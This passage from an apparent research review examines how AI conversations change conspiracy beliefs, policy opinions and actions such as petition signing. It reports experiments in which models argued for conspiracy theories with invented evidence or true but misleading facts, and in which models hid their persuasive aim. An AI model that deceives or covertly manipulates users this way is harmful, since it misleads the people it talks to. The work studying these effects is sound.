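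Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), an independent Dutch and German team, did find a difference, but it was the opposite of what they had predicted. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, they studied 554 British and American participants who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Compared with a control chat, the conversation reduced belief by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking to a person. The team excluded 87 people who saw through the deception, so those who remained in that group may have been more trusting than average. The exclusions do not affect the 7.9-point result, which confirms the original finding at about half to two-thirds of its size, on a topic that mattered more to participants than the Kennedy assassination probably does.

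Trust in AI slightly increases the effect. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments for *Just the Facts*, each additional point on a seven-point trust scale added 2.1 points to the reduction in conspiracy belief. But belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with relatively low trust, so deference to AI cannot be the main explanation.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

If evidence is what persuades people, a model should be more persuasive when it argues against a false theory than when it argues for it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory. It was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except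 the third. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the model was arguing, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retrained to remove its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
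| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, unrestricted models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them. Both effects are changes in belief from before to after the conversation, because the experiments had no control group. But belief barely changed in the control groups of the other conspiracy experiments.

The average effects were similar, but in the first experiment 16% of people moved by 40 points or more after a debunking conversation, compared with 7% after a promoting one. Promotion mostly persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it.

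Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect when promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its debunking almost as strong. Part of the reason is that it failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, and belief fell sharply in those. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's promoting effect by choosing true but misleading facts. Checking individual claims would not catch this. Without any instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

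Participants who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second model rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The correction came within minutes and with an explicit warning. The new beliefs were therefore easy to reverse under favourable conditions, but someone misled by a chatbot at home might never see a correction.

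The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect. Even after participants talked to Claude or Grok, the share who would post in support rose by only about nine points, which was not quite statistically significant. People seem to need more confidence to repeat a dubious claim in public than to find it plausible.

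### Why these beliefs moved

These reductions in conspiracy belief look like the opposite of the minimal effects of campaigns. Conversations of a few minutes shifted beliefs that people held with about 80% confidence, and the change lasted for two months. The shift is typical in size for AI but unusually persistent, since most of the effect on British policy opinions had faded five to ten months later.

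One explanation is that conspiracy theories rest on specific factual claims, which a model can rebut. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave can learn that a rod held it out. Two findings support this explanation. The effect collapsed without evidence, and Boissin and colleagues found that other unfounded beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by only 5 points, half as much as conspiracy beliefs. However, those other beliefs came from people who had not named a conspiracy theory, and they may differ in other ways.

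Believers may also never have heard a detailed rebuttal, much as voters may know little about an obscure candidate, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Just the Facts*, people who said they had heard many counterarguments, or had discussed the theory with people who disagreed, changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else. That measure ignores the quality of the arguments, so these people may have heard many dismissals but no detailed rebuttal. However, people who described the counterarguments they knew as weak should have had the most to gain from better ones, and they changed their beliefs less than others, perhaps because they find every counterargument weak.

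The absence of party loyalty does not fully explain these reductions, because belief also falls in theories tied to a party. The theory that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election is closely tied to support for Trump, yet belief in it fell by 10.6 points in the 2024 experiments. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI reduced the confidence of 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The effects of the conversations about Trump and Kirk also did not reliably differ by party. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that belief can fall even when a theory has deep ties to religious and ethnic prejudice.

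Still, a Republican can stop believing in election fraud without becoming less loyal to the party. Party loyalty may strongly affect whom people vote for but have much less effect on whether they believe a particular event took place.

The last explanation is that the model answers the person's own evidence. The weak effect of the fact list after the Trump and Kirk shootings and the strong effect of a single tailored message both fit this. But the fact list also differed from the conversation in making no argument against any particular theory. A cleaner test would compare a rebuttal of the participant's own reasons with an equally long and detailed rebuttal of somebody else's. Tailoring added little in the British policy experiments, so it may matter mainly for beliefs that people support with unusual evidence.

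### Objections

All the participants were paid survey-takers, who may be more open to argument than other believers. Costello and colleagues reply in *Just the Facts* that people signed up without knowing the study was about conspiracy theories, and that few left when they found out. In the 2024 article they also report an 11-point effect in a sample from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents are less attentive. These replies address people who avoid the topic, but not people who never take surveys. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the method would work on active members of conspiracy groups, and that few entrenched believers are likely to seek out a debunking chatbot.

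Participants may also have lowered their ratings to please the researchers. The evidence cited against this is the two-month follow-up and the promotion experiments, where beliefs rose but willingness to post in support of the theory hardly did. Both should have risen if people were just trying to please. Two rows of the first table offer better evidence. Telling participants that the AI wanted to change their minds did not increase the effect. The model that argued without evidence made its aim just as plain by saying the theory was false, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. Politeness therefore probably accounts for no more than about a third of the original effect.

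A third objection is that the beliefs were shallow. Most of the 2024 participants could name a conspiracy theory when asked, and the Kennedy assassination was the most common subject. Someone who finds such a theory plausible but doesn't care much about it loses little by dropping it. Costello and colleagues reply that the conversation worked even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. But the effect on them was 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), which is roughly a third to a half of the average effect. The gap was smaller in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, where belief fell 9.8 points among people who considered their theory very important and 14.7 among the rest, and this difference could be chance. The objection therefore supports a lower estimate for committed believers, but not the conclusion that the conversation had no effect on them.

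A lower belief rating may not change what people do. The experiments measured intentions to unfollow accounts, join protests and share posts, but not whether people did so. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's stated willingness to share posts predicted their real behaviour online reasonably well. That supports the result on sharing, but it is weak evidence about more consequential acts, such as getting vaccinated or staying away from a rally.

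### From conspiracy theories to political preferences

Some of these findings should carry over to politics, where banning facts also made models much less persuasive. A conversation was about 25% more effective than a single tailored message for conspiracy theories and roughly 50% more effective for policy issues, so in both cases much of the effect comes from what the model writes first. The promotion experiments also suggest that a campaign could use a model to persuade people even when the facts were against it, unless the model's developer had made it refuse to mislead.

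There is less reason to expect political effects to last as long, because a voter who has heard the case for a candidate will soon hear the case against, while someone who has learned why the flag on the moon stood out is unlikely to meet a new argument about it the following week. A correction easily reversed newly acquired conspiracy beliefs, which suggests that hearing the other side could matter a lot. None of these experiments tested what happens when someone argues for the conspiracy theory again after a debunking.

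Correcting a factual belief does not necessarily change a vote. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting Republicans who believe the 2020 election was stolen, randomly assigning half to a conversation about the fraud claims, and later asking both groups whom they intend to vote for.

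## How fast the effects fade

A debunking conversation can lower belief in a conspiracy theory for at least two months, but changes in political opinion fade much faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their British participants again after five to ten months, about a seventh of AI's effect on their policy opinions remained. A campaign needs a change to last only until people vote, so how fast the effect fades matters as much as how much of it is eventually lost.

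### Measuring what is left

Retention is the share of the immediate persuasive effect that remains later. Measuring it requires a control group at the later date too, because events in the meantime may have changed everyone's opinions.

The people who answer a follow-up survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose the road-charge chatbot moved half of its participants by 12 points and the rest by 4, and only the first half answers the follow-up. If half of every change has faded, the follow-up shows an effect of 6 points. Dividing 6 by the original average of 8 gives a retention of 75%, although the true figure is 50%. Dividing by the immediate effect on the same people, which is 12, avoids this error, but the result describes only those who answered the follow-up.

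*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and Hackenburg and colleagues both measure the immediate and later effects in the same people. Chen and colleagues instead calculated the immediate effect from nearly all of their participants and the five-week effect from the two-thirds who returned, who were about two years older on average. The share who did not return was 32% in the control group, 35% in the chatbot groups and 36% in the group that watched the advocate's video. These differences are small, and the groups that returned still resembled each other in their earlier political opinions.

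Asking people the same question repeatedly could also make effects look more durable than they are. A participant who answered 60 after the conversation may remember that answer a month later and repeat it to be consistent. Control participants may do the same, but no argument had changed the answers they repeat. Researchers could test for this by asking a random subset of participants for their opinion only at the follow-up.

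In their experiment on the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later, and 84% answered. The immediate effect had been so small that directly comparing the groups was unlikely to detect what remained. They instead checked whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point. On average, someone who had moved by 10 points was still 3.4 points away, which they interpret as 34% retention. The figure falls to 25% if everyone who didn't answer is assumed to have returned to their original opinion.

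This method can find retention even if nobody was persuaded. Suppose everyone's answers vary at random by a few points from one survey to the next. Someone who happened to answer too low before the conversation will probably answer higher both straight afterwards and a month later. The two changes are therefore correlated, and the method gives a retention of nearly 50%. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, the method recovered the true retention, but the simulated participants made no random errors before or straight after the conversation, so the simulations could not reveal this problem.

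The direct comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't have this weakness. It suggests that 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but this remainder is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap in stated votes for Harris was still 3.0 people in a hundred (interval 0.4 to 5.5), compared with 3.1 originally, while the gap in stated votes for Trump had fallen from 2.2 to 0.0 (−2.6 to 2.6). There is no obvious reason for one effect to last and the other to vanish, so the difference is most likely due to chance.

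### How quickly advertising fades

Televised campaign ads provide a comparison for how fast the effects of language models fade. The Texas experiment in *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) was run with Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. The researchers randomly varied when and how heavily his ads ran in different media markets, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. Most of the early gain of 5.4 percentage points was gone within a week or two of the broadcasts, and the rest later disappeared.

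Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) found a slightly more durable effect of advertising in *How Quickly We Forget*, which covers the 2000 presidential election and several state and congressional races in 2006. Most of the effect faded quickly, but in the presidential election some of it lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races, the immediate effects were larger but faded faster and more completely. Hill and colleagues did not assign advertisements at random, so their results depend on how well they accounted for other differences between places and dates.

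One explanation for why an advertisement's effect drops quickly and then levels off is that people form opinions in two ways. Some people answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind, so an advertisement affects their answer only while they remember it. Others adjust their overall view of the candidate as they watch and keep the new view after forgetting the reason for it. An audience that contains both kinds of people, or in which most people do a little of both, would produce this pattern.

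Both studies relied mostly on polls that interviewed different people each day, so participants dropping out or remembering earlier answers had little influence on the results. These problems could affect the follow-ups to AI conversations, and this difference makes AI's effects look somewhat more durable in comparison.

### AI effects after one month and after ten

The table below shows every effect converted to points on a 0 to 100 scale. For the 19-model study, the remaining effect is approximate, based on the published shares and GPT-4o's immediate effect. The row for Lin and colleagues shows the gap between people who talked to opposing models, so each model's own effect was about half as large.

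| Persuader and topic | Time since | Immediate effect | Effect left | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, British policies (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | 1 month | about 9 | 3 to 4 | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbot, US immigration policy (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 9.1 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Advocate's video, US immigration policy (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 8.7 | 4.9 | 56% |
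| Opposing chatbots, US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | over 1 month | 2.9 | 0.8 | 26% |
| AI, British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human persuaders, British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

After about a month, people kept between a quarter and just over half of the change in their opinions. That is much more than the Texas voters kept after seeing advertisements, but AI may not be the reason. The effect of Chen and colleagues' video faded no faster than that of their chatbot, even though viewers only watched it. Each of their two retention figures could be off by 20 percentage points or more, so a moderate difference between chatbot and video remains possible. Still, their results suggest that the topic and the survey setting explain more of the durability than AI does.

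Retention also depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues' 57% is for the average of their three questions. When they counted only people who supported each policy, the effect on the question about in-state college tuition fell from 15.5 percentage points to 6.9, so 45% of it remained. (Their main text gives rounded figures of 13 and 5.) Retention on the other two questions was 37% and 45%. Many new supporters had probably moved only just past neutral, so a small shift back removed them from the count.

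The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues covers the longest period. In September 2026, they asked participants in their attitude experiments to rate the same policies again, and more than two-thirds (2,782 people) did. For most, about ten months had passed since the conversation. The remaining effect was 1.9 points for AI (interval 0.4 to 3.3) and 0.4 points for human persuaders (−1.1 to 1.9). AI's lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4).

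The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but people who had talked with AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked with humans. AI's lead also remained after corrections for uneven dropout. It is less clear that AI's effect fades more slowly. The interval for the share of the effect that lasted runs from zero to about a quarter for the human persuaders, and it is almost the same for AI.

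### Fast loss, then slow loss

If an effect lost the same proportion of its remaining size every month, the decay would be exponential. After *t* months, the share left would be

retention = e^(−kt)

where *k* sets the speed. A retention of 14% after ten months requires *k* to be 0.197, and the effect then halves every three and a half months. After one month, 82% of it should still be there. But GPT-4o's effect on similar British policy questions had already fallen to between 36% and 42% by then.

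Extrapolating from the one-month result errs in the other direction, predicting too small an effect after ten months. If 39% of the effect survived each month, AI's 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.001 in that time. Even with the higher retention that Chen and colleagues found, 57% after five weeks, only about 0.1 points would remain, well below the 1.9 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

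Both results fit a curve with two parts, such as one where 56% of the effect disappears within the first month and the other 44% halves every six months. The table compares this curve with the two exponential ones.

| Months since the conversation | Exponential, matched to the ten-month result | Exponential, matched to the one-month result | Fast loss, then slow loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 39% | 39% |
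| 3 | 55% | 6% | 31% |
| 6 | 31% | 0.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.01% | 14% |

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two results like these, so the fit in the last column is not evidence for that curve. The large error of a single exponential curve is better evidence. Some participants had their conversation only five months before the follow-up, but even if all of them had, an exponential curve would imply that 67% of the initial effect remained after one month. If ten months had passed, even the lowest plausible effect at that point, 0.4 points, would imply about 71%.

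But the two results come from different experiments. GPT-4o produced the one-month figure, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 contributed to the later one. The policies also differed, and participants in the later experiments had several conversations each, mostly on different issues. The decay could still be exponential if the newer models' effects faded much more slowly from the start. The share of their effect remaining after a month would have to be about twice GPT-4o's, which seems unlikely but possible. The effects of advertising in the 2000 presidential election also dropped quickly and left a lasting remainder, which makes the two-part curve more plausible.

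A better test would randomly split the participants in one experiment into four groups and question one after a week, one after a month, one after six months and one after a year. *Talk2AI* (2026) criticises researchers for often treating attitude change as a single end-point. Its dataset follows people through several waves of conversations, so it is better suited to studying how trust and opinions develop during regular use than how the effect of one conversation fades.

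### What might make a change last

How fast the effects fade probably depends on the kind of belief. Roughly half to three-quarters of the change in opinions on policies and candidates faded within about a month, perhaps because people keep hearing about immigration and presidential candidates. Changes in conspiracy beliefs did not fade this way.

Two experiments on more general attitudes also found durable changes, though only over two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a conversation could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was 0.187 scale points (about 0.41 standard deviations) both immediately and 14 days later, but the estimate is imprecise enough that nearly half of the effect could have faded. The conversation also invited people to reflect instead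 of arguing for one side of a public dispute, and participants probably heard few arguments against intellectual humility in the following two weeks.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgments persisted after 14 to 16 days. The researchers caution that this is too short to show whether the changes would last for months. They also planned for large effects, which they calculated would need as few as 35 participants, so the experiment may have been too small to measure fading accurately.

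Psychologists have often argued that opinions last longer when people think carefully about the arguments behind them. If AI's long, rapid messages leave less time for careful thought than a human's short ones, AI's effects should fade faster. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find faster fading, but their estimate for human messages is too uncertain for a strong test. Chen and colleagues' results also give the theory little support. People who talked with the chatbot typed about 100 words of their own, which should have engaged them more than watching a video, yet the two groups kept nearly the same share of their opinion change.

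Remembering the conversation might also matter. Lin and colleagues asked participants at the follow-up what they recalled. Those who remembered something had kept 17 percentage points more of their change in candidate preference than those who remembered nothing, but the interval runs from −5 to 40. People who already cared about the subject may also have been more likely to remember the conversation.

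Lin and colleagues found no clear sign that changes in candidate preference faded more among people who follow the news closely. We would expect them to fade more if fresh counterarguments were responsible, which is the most obvious reason for a political opinion to drift back, especially during a campaign. Among Harris supporters, the change in how likely they said they were to vote lasted slightly longer in those who followed election news more closely, but this was one of several comparisons and could be chance. The news includes arguments for both candidates, so following it could reinforce the AI's case as well as undermine it.

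Researchers would have to control what people hear after the conversation to learn whether its effect fades because people forget the arguments or because they hear opposing ones. They could, for example, send a random half of the participants an opposing argument a week later. If the other half's opinions drifted back just as quickly, forgetting would be the main cause. This matters to campaigns because a reminder might restore the effect of a forgotten argument but would do less for one that a rival had answered.

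How an AI presents itself may also affect how long its effects last. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), people talked about the environment with animated AI characters, and 287 of them returned about two months later. Those who had talked with a beluga whale still differed most clearly from the control group. But the experiment included several characters, so one could easily have stood out by chance.

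### A small remainder or a lasting trace

AI's effect shrank by 86% within a year, which appears to support the minimal-effects baseline, though 1.9 points remained. That result concerns British policies, on which people are easier to persuade than about presidential candidates. In the American election, each model moved candidate preference by about 1.4 points. If 26% of that effect lasted, less than 0.4 points would remain after little more than a month. The effects of early canvassing and advertising in American campaigns disappeared in a similar way.

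On the other hand, most people would be surprised to find any measurable effect after ten months, since the British participants had typically been paid to talk to a stranger or a machine for about 14 minutes. The remaining effect is larger than the immediate effect of the average 2016 campaign advertisement, which moved ratings of a candidate by 1.2 points, although opinions of candidates are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* on the experiments by Lin and colleagues, argues that the initial shifts should not be dismissed as volatile and inconsequential, because a third of the effect remained after a month. But the figure of one third depends on a method that can count random variation as retention, which weakens the argument.

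The evidence for lasting effects is stronger for policy opinions than for votes. Three experiments found clear effects on policy opinions after a month or more, and the longest follow-up, which took place after ten months for most participants, still found one. For candidates, one study found a small immediate effect in one election, but what remained of it later was too small to measure reliably. The minimal-effects baseline concerns candidates, so the follow-ups on policy neither confirm nor refute it.

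Fading cannot fully explain why campaigns change so few votes, since even canvassing in the last weeks before an American general election had almost no effect. But it limits what a campaign can gain by starting early. In Massachusetts, a chatbot moved opinion on legalising psychedelics by about 11 points in either direction. If that effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect on British policies, about 4 points would remain on election day among people who had the conversation a month earlier, and more would remain among those who had it in the final week.

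## Whether changed opinions lead to votes and actions

The minimal-effects baseline is about which candidate people choose, while most AI experiments measure how much people agree with a statement, and nobody can calculate one from the other. Suppose the road-charge chatbot raises agreement with the charge by 8 points among voters in a city where one candidate for mayor supports the charge and the other opposes it. If the charge makes up a tenth of what voters weigh when comparing the candidates, the comparison shifts by only 0.8 points, and only voters who were almost undecided will switch. But the chatbot could also win votes without changing anyone's agreement, by getting supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home to vote.

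The size of an effect on opinions therefore doesn't reliably predict how many extra votes it will produce. Researchers have to measure behaviour directly to learn how AI persuasion affects it.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues on whether talking to a language model leads people to sign petitions. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults and randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and then chatted with a model for about seven minutes. In most cases the model was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group, about a fifth of participants, discussed a neutral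 topic such as recycling.

Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition by entering their name and email address on its website, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and clicking a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

Conversations with a persuasive model raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the September 2025 experiment and by 19.7 points in the March 2026 one. The later experiment used newer models, new strategies and some different petitions, so the larger effect doesn't necessarily mean the models had improved.

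The conversations also affected what people did with money, though less strongly. In September, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation. Those who had talked with a persuasive model gave 8p more on average, or 4.9% of the bonus. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the organisation keep other money they had raised, rather than redirect it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In a task where people could click up to 100 times to raise more money, they made only 2.3 more clicks, a difference that was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

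The effect on signing was much larger than changes in opinion can easily explain. In March, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. If opinions had followed a bell curve and everyone had moved by the same amount, at most 6 people in a hundred would have crossed any given level of support. The actual increase in signing was about 20 in a hundred. Many of the extra signatures probably came from people who already supported the cause enough to sign but had not done so.

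Some of these people might have signed after a simpler request. The control group's chat never mentioned the petition, so the measured effect combines the effect of the model's arguments with the effect of asking people to sign. Adding a group that read only a one-sentence request would show how much the conversation added.

### Different strategies for opinions and actions

In the March experiment, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared eight strategies for getting people to sign. The table shows how much each strategy raised signing compared with the neutral chat. The fourth row gives an approximate average for four strategies, calculated from the overall result.

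| What the model did | Rise in signing (people in a hundred) |
|---|---|
| Chose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Helped the participant plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asked for small commitments that led up to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Appealed to emotion, to the participant's self-image, to future regret or to what one person's action achieves | about 19 |
| Gave facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

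Giving facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. In September, the instruction to use facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, yet the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). Claim density, which helps explain how AI changes opinions, therefore seems to matter much less for actions. Still, a gain of 16 points is large, and the choice of strategy changed the result by only 7.5 points.

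The researchers found no sign that the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in September and 0.18 in March, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

These correlations rest on only 15 combinations of model and instruction in September and eight strategies in March. The usual 95% intervals therefore run from about −0.5 to 0.5 for September and from −0.6 to 0.8 for March, so the true correlation could still be moderate, and in March even strong. Noise also makes any real relationship look weaker. Each March strategy had about 1,000 participants, so chance could shift its estimated effect on signing by up to about three points, which is a large error when all eight effects lie within 7.5 points of each other.

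There were nevertheless enough conditions to detect a strong relationship with opinions. How much participants said they had learned from a version correlated with its effect on support at 0.87 in September and 0.85 in March, but with its effect on signing at only about −0.15 both times. The strong correlations with support therefore add to the evidence from the two near-zero correlations that information affects opinions and actions differently.

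The correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so they also don't show that changing someone's mind has no effect on what that person does. Suppose one version turns ten opponents into mild supporters, two of whom sign, and gets 14 existing supporters to sign, for a total of 16 signatures. Another changes nobody's mind but gets 21 existing supporters to sign. The first version changed more opinions but collected fewer signatures, even though two people signed because it had changed their minds.

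The results cast doubt on whether the instruction or model that changes opinions most in an experiment would also get the most people to act.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people prefer, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on a preference they already have. The petition experiments show both. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. The researchers concluded that supporters' lack of room to move on the opinion scale did not fully explain this pattern, but they had not planned the analysis in advance.

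In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, preferences also moved mostly among people who opposed the candidate the model promoted, while only that candidate's supporters became more likely to say they would vote. Most supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100%. Among the others, Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris model rated their chance of voting 5.2 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Trump model (interval 2.3 to 8.0). The corresponding gap for Trump supporters was 4.0 points (1.2 to 6.9).

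The models mobilised supporters less reliably in the other two countries. In Canada, neither candidate's model clearly raised its supporters' stated chance of voting. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters rated their chance of voting 4.4 points higher after talking with his model than after talking with his rival's. Nawrocki's supporters rated theirs 2.0 points lower after talking with his model than with Trzaskowski's, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

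Field experiments also suggest that getting supporters to vote is easier than changing whom people vote for. Working America's canvassing in North Carolina raised turnout by nearly two percentage points, while personal contact late in a campaign shifted candidate choice by an average of 0.58 points. Northeastern University (2026) notes that research has generally favoured face-to-face canvassing over less personal methods such as mail and phone calls. The campaign group Vote Forward estimates in its *2025 Results* that its letters to voters raised turnout in a Pennsylvania court election by 0.3 to 0.5 points. It adds that such effects have shrunk as more campaigns contact the same voters.

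The political chatbot Resistbot raised turnout before the current generation of language models. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, analysed an experiment in which Resistbot reminded its users to vote and told them where and when they could. Turnout rose by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election, and experiments in 2018 had found smaller gains. The reminder contained no argument about candidates and went to people who already used the chatbot.

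The 0.58-point persuasion effect adds only about 1.2 votes per hundred people to the margin, even though a switched vote counts twice. Canvassing would add nearly two if it raised turnout as much as it did in North Carolina and everyone it mobilised was a supporter. If AI is better at prompting action than at changing loyalties, its main use in a general election may be to reach people who already agree with the campaign.

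### Raising money against professional fundraisers

The petition experiments had no human persuaders, but Hackenburg and colleagues included some in a test of donations. Eighteen canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so its canvassers knew the cause, although they had to work in a typed chat. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After chatting for a median of ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

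Talking with Claude raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat (interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). Claude's effect was 14.7 points larger than the canvassers' (11.3 to 18.1), because more people donated and donors gave more.

Claude was about three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations, compared with 1.9 times in the researchers' contest over policy opinions. The estimate of the canvassers' effect is too imprecise to show that AI's advantage is larger for donations than for opinions. But the result is evidence that AI's advantage over people extends to at least one kind of action, even though opinions and actions were only weakly linked in the petition experiments.

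The models in the petition experiments increased donations by only 4.9% of the bonus, perhaps because their instructions were to get a signature, while Claude's were to get a donation.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect, and Claude's lead over the canvassers had shrunk to 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0). The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and it could easily have missed a small effect. After five to ten months, 14% of AI's effect on policy opinions survived. If the same share of Claude's effect had survived here, it would be 3 points. The control group had only 341 people at the start, so even the original comparison had a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

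It matters less if a persuasive effect fades when people act on the spot. A donation or signature still counts after the person has forgotten the reason for it, but an effect on voting has to last until the person fills in a ballot.

### What is known about actual votes

Almost all the evidence on whether language models change votes comes from what people say they will do. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's arguments about immigration and schools also increased stated support for candidates who shared the views it had argued for. This suggests that changing people's opinions on an issue can also change which candidate they prefer, at least straight after the conversation.

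The options on the ballot also affect how many preferences become votes. The Polish gaps in stated votes were 9.5 percentage points for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki in the first round, when other candidates were also standing. When Lin and colleagues asked about a run-off between the two men, the gaps were 11.4 and 13.3. Someone who supports a minor candidate can come to prefer Nawrocki to Trzaskowski and still vote for the minor candidate in the first round, but can't do so in the run-off.

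In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave 1,463 Californians either a chatbot that answered questions about a ballot measure or the official voter guide from which it drew its answers. The experiment took place in October 2024, and 901 of the participants reported on their votes after election day. The chatbot group was 0.7 percentage points less likely to have voted on the measure and 2.3 points less likely to have voted for president, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

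Support for the three measures was 1.0, 8.6 and 9.0 points higher in the chatbot group, but the margins of error were 11 to 13 points, so the results are consistent with no effect or a very large one. The chatbot was also neutral, and the other group read the same official material, so the experiment provides little evidence about chatbots that argue for one side.

Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, in which people who used an AI voter guide became more likely to say they would vote. Together with the BallotBot result, this is a reason to be cautious about treating stated intentions as a sign of what people will do. However, the two chatbots differed, and neither experiment was designed to test whether people did what they had said.

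### How far a signature stands in for a vote

Signing a petition with one's real name and email address is stronger evidence of influence than ticking a box on an agreement scale. But signing takes about a minute, during a survey people have already agreed to take for pay. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also easier than giving away money one has earned. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasiveness may differ when more is at stake, such as when people choose a candidate or make a large donation.

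Voting differs from signing a petition in other ways too. Most participants had probably never seen the petition before, so many people who were willing to sign hadn't yet done so, whereas campaigns and news coverage have usually reminded people about an election for months. The petitions also had no rivals, so signing one to protect trees didn't require abandoning another cause, as voting for the other party does.

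The petition results are therefore a better guide to small acts that people can complete during a conversation, such as joining a mailing list or writing to a representative, than to voting. They are a better guide to turnout than to candidate choice, because people who turn out, like people who sign, are acting on a view they already hold. Even so, the persuasive chats raised signing by 13 to 20 points, while Resistbot's reminders and Working America's visits each raised turnout by only about two.

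Researchers could measure turnout directly by offering a chatbot conversation to a random half of a list of registered voters, then checking public records to see who voted. Ballots are secret, so measuring candidate choice would require randomising whole precincts and comparing official vote counts, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with digital advertisements.

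## Reaching people outside paid surveys

In nearly all of the AI experiments, researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot. A campaign has to get people to talk to it voluntarily, and most people who receive a political message ignore it.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person first receives a message, by noticing it and taking in its content, and then accepts or rejects it. The chance that the message changes the person's mind is the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received.

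Paid experiments raise the chance that people receive the message to nearly 100%, because participants must watch the video or have the conversation to get paid.

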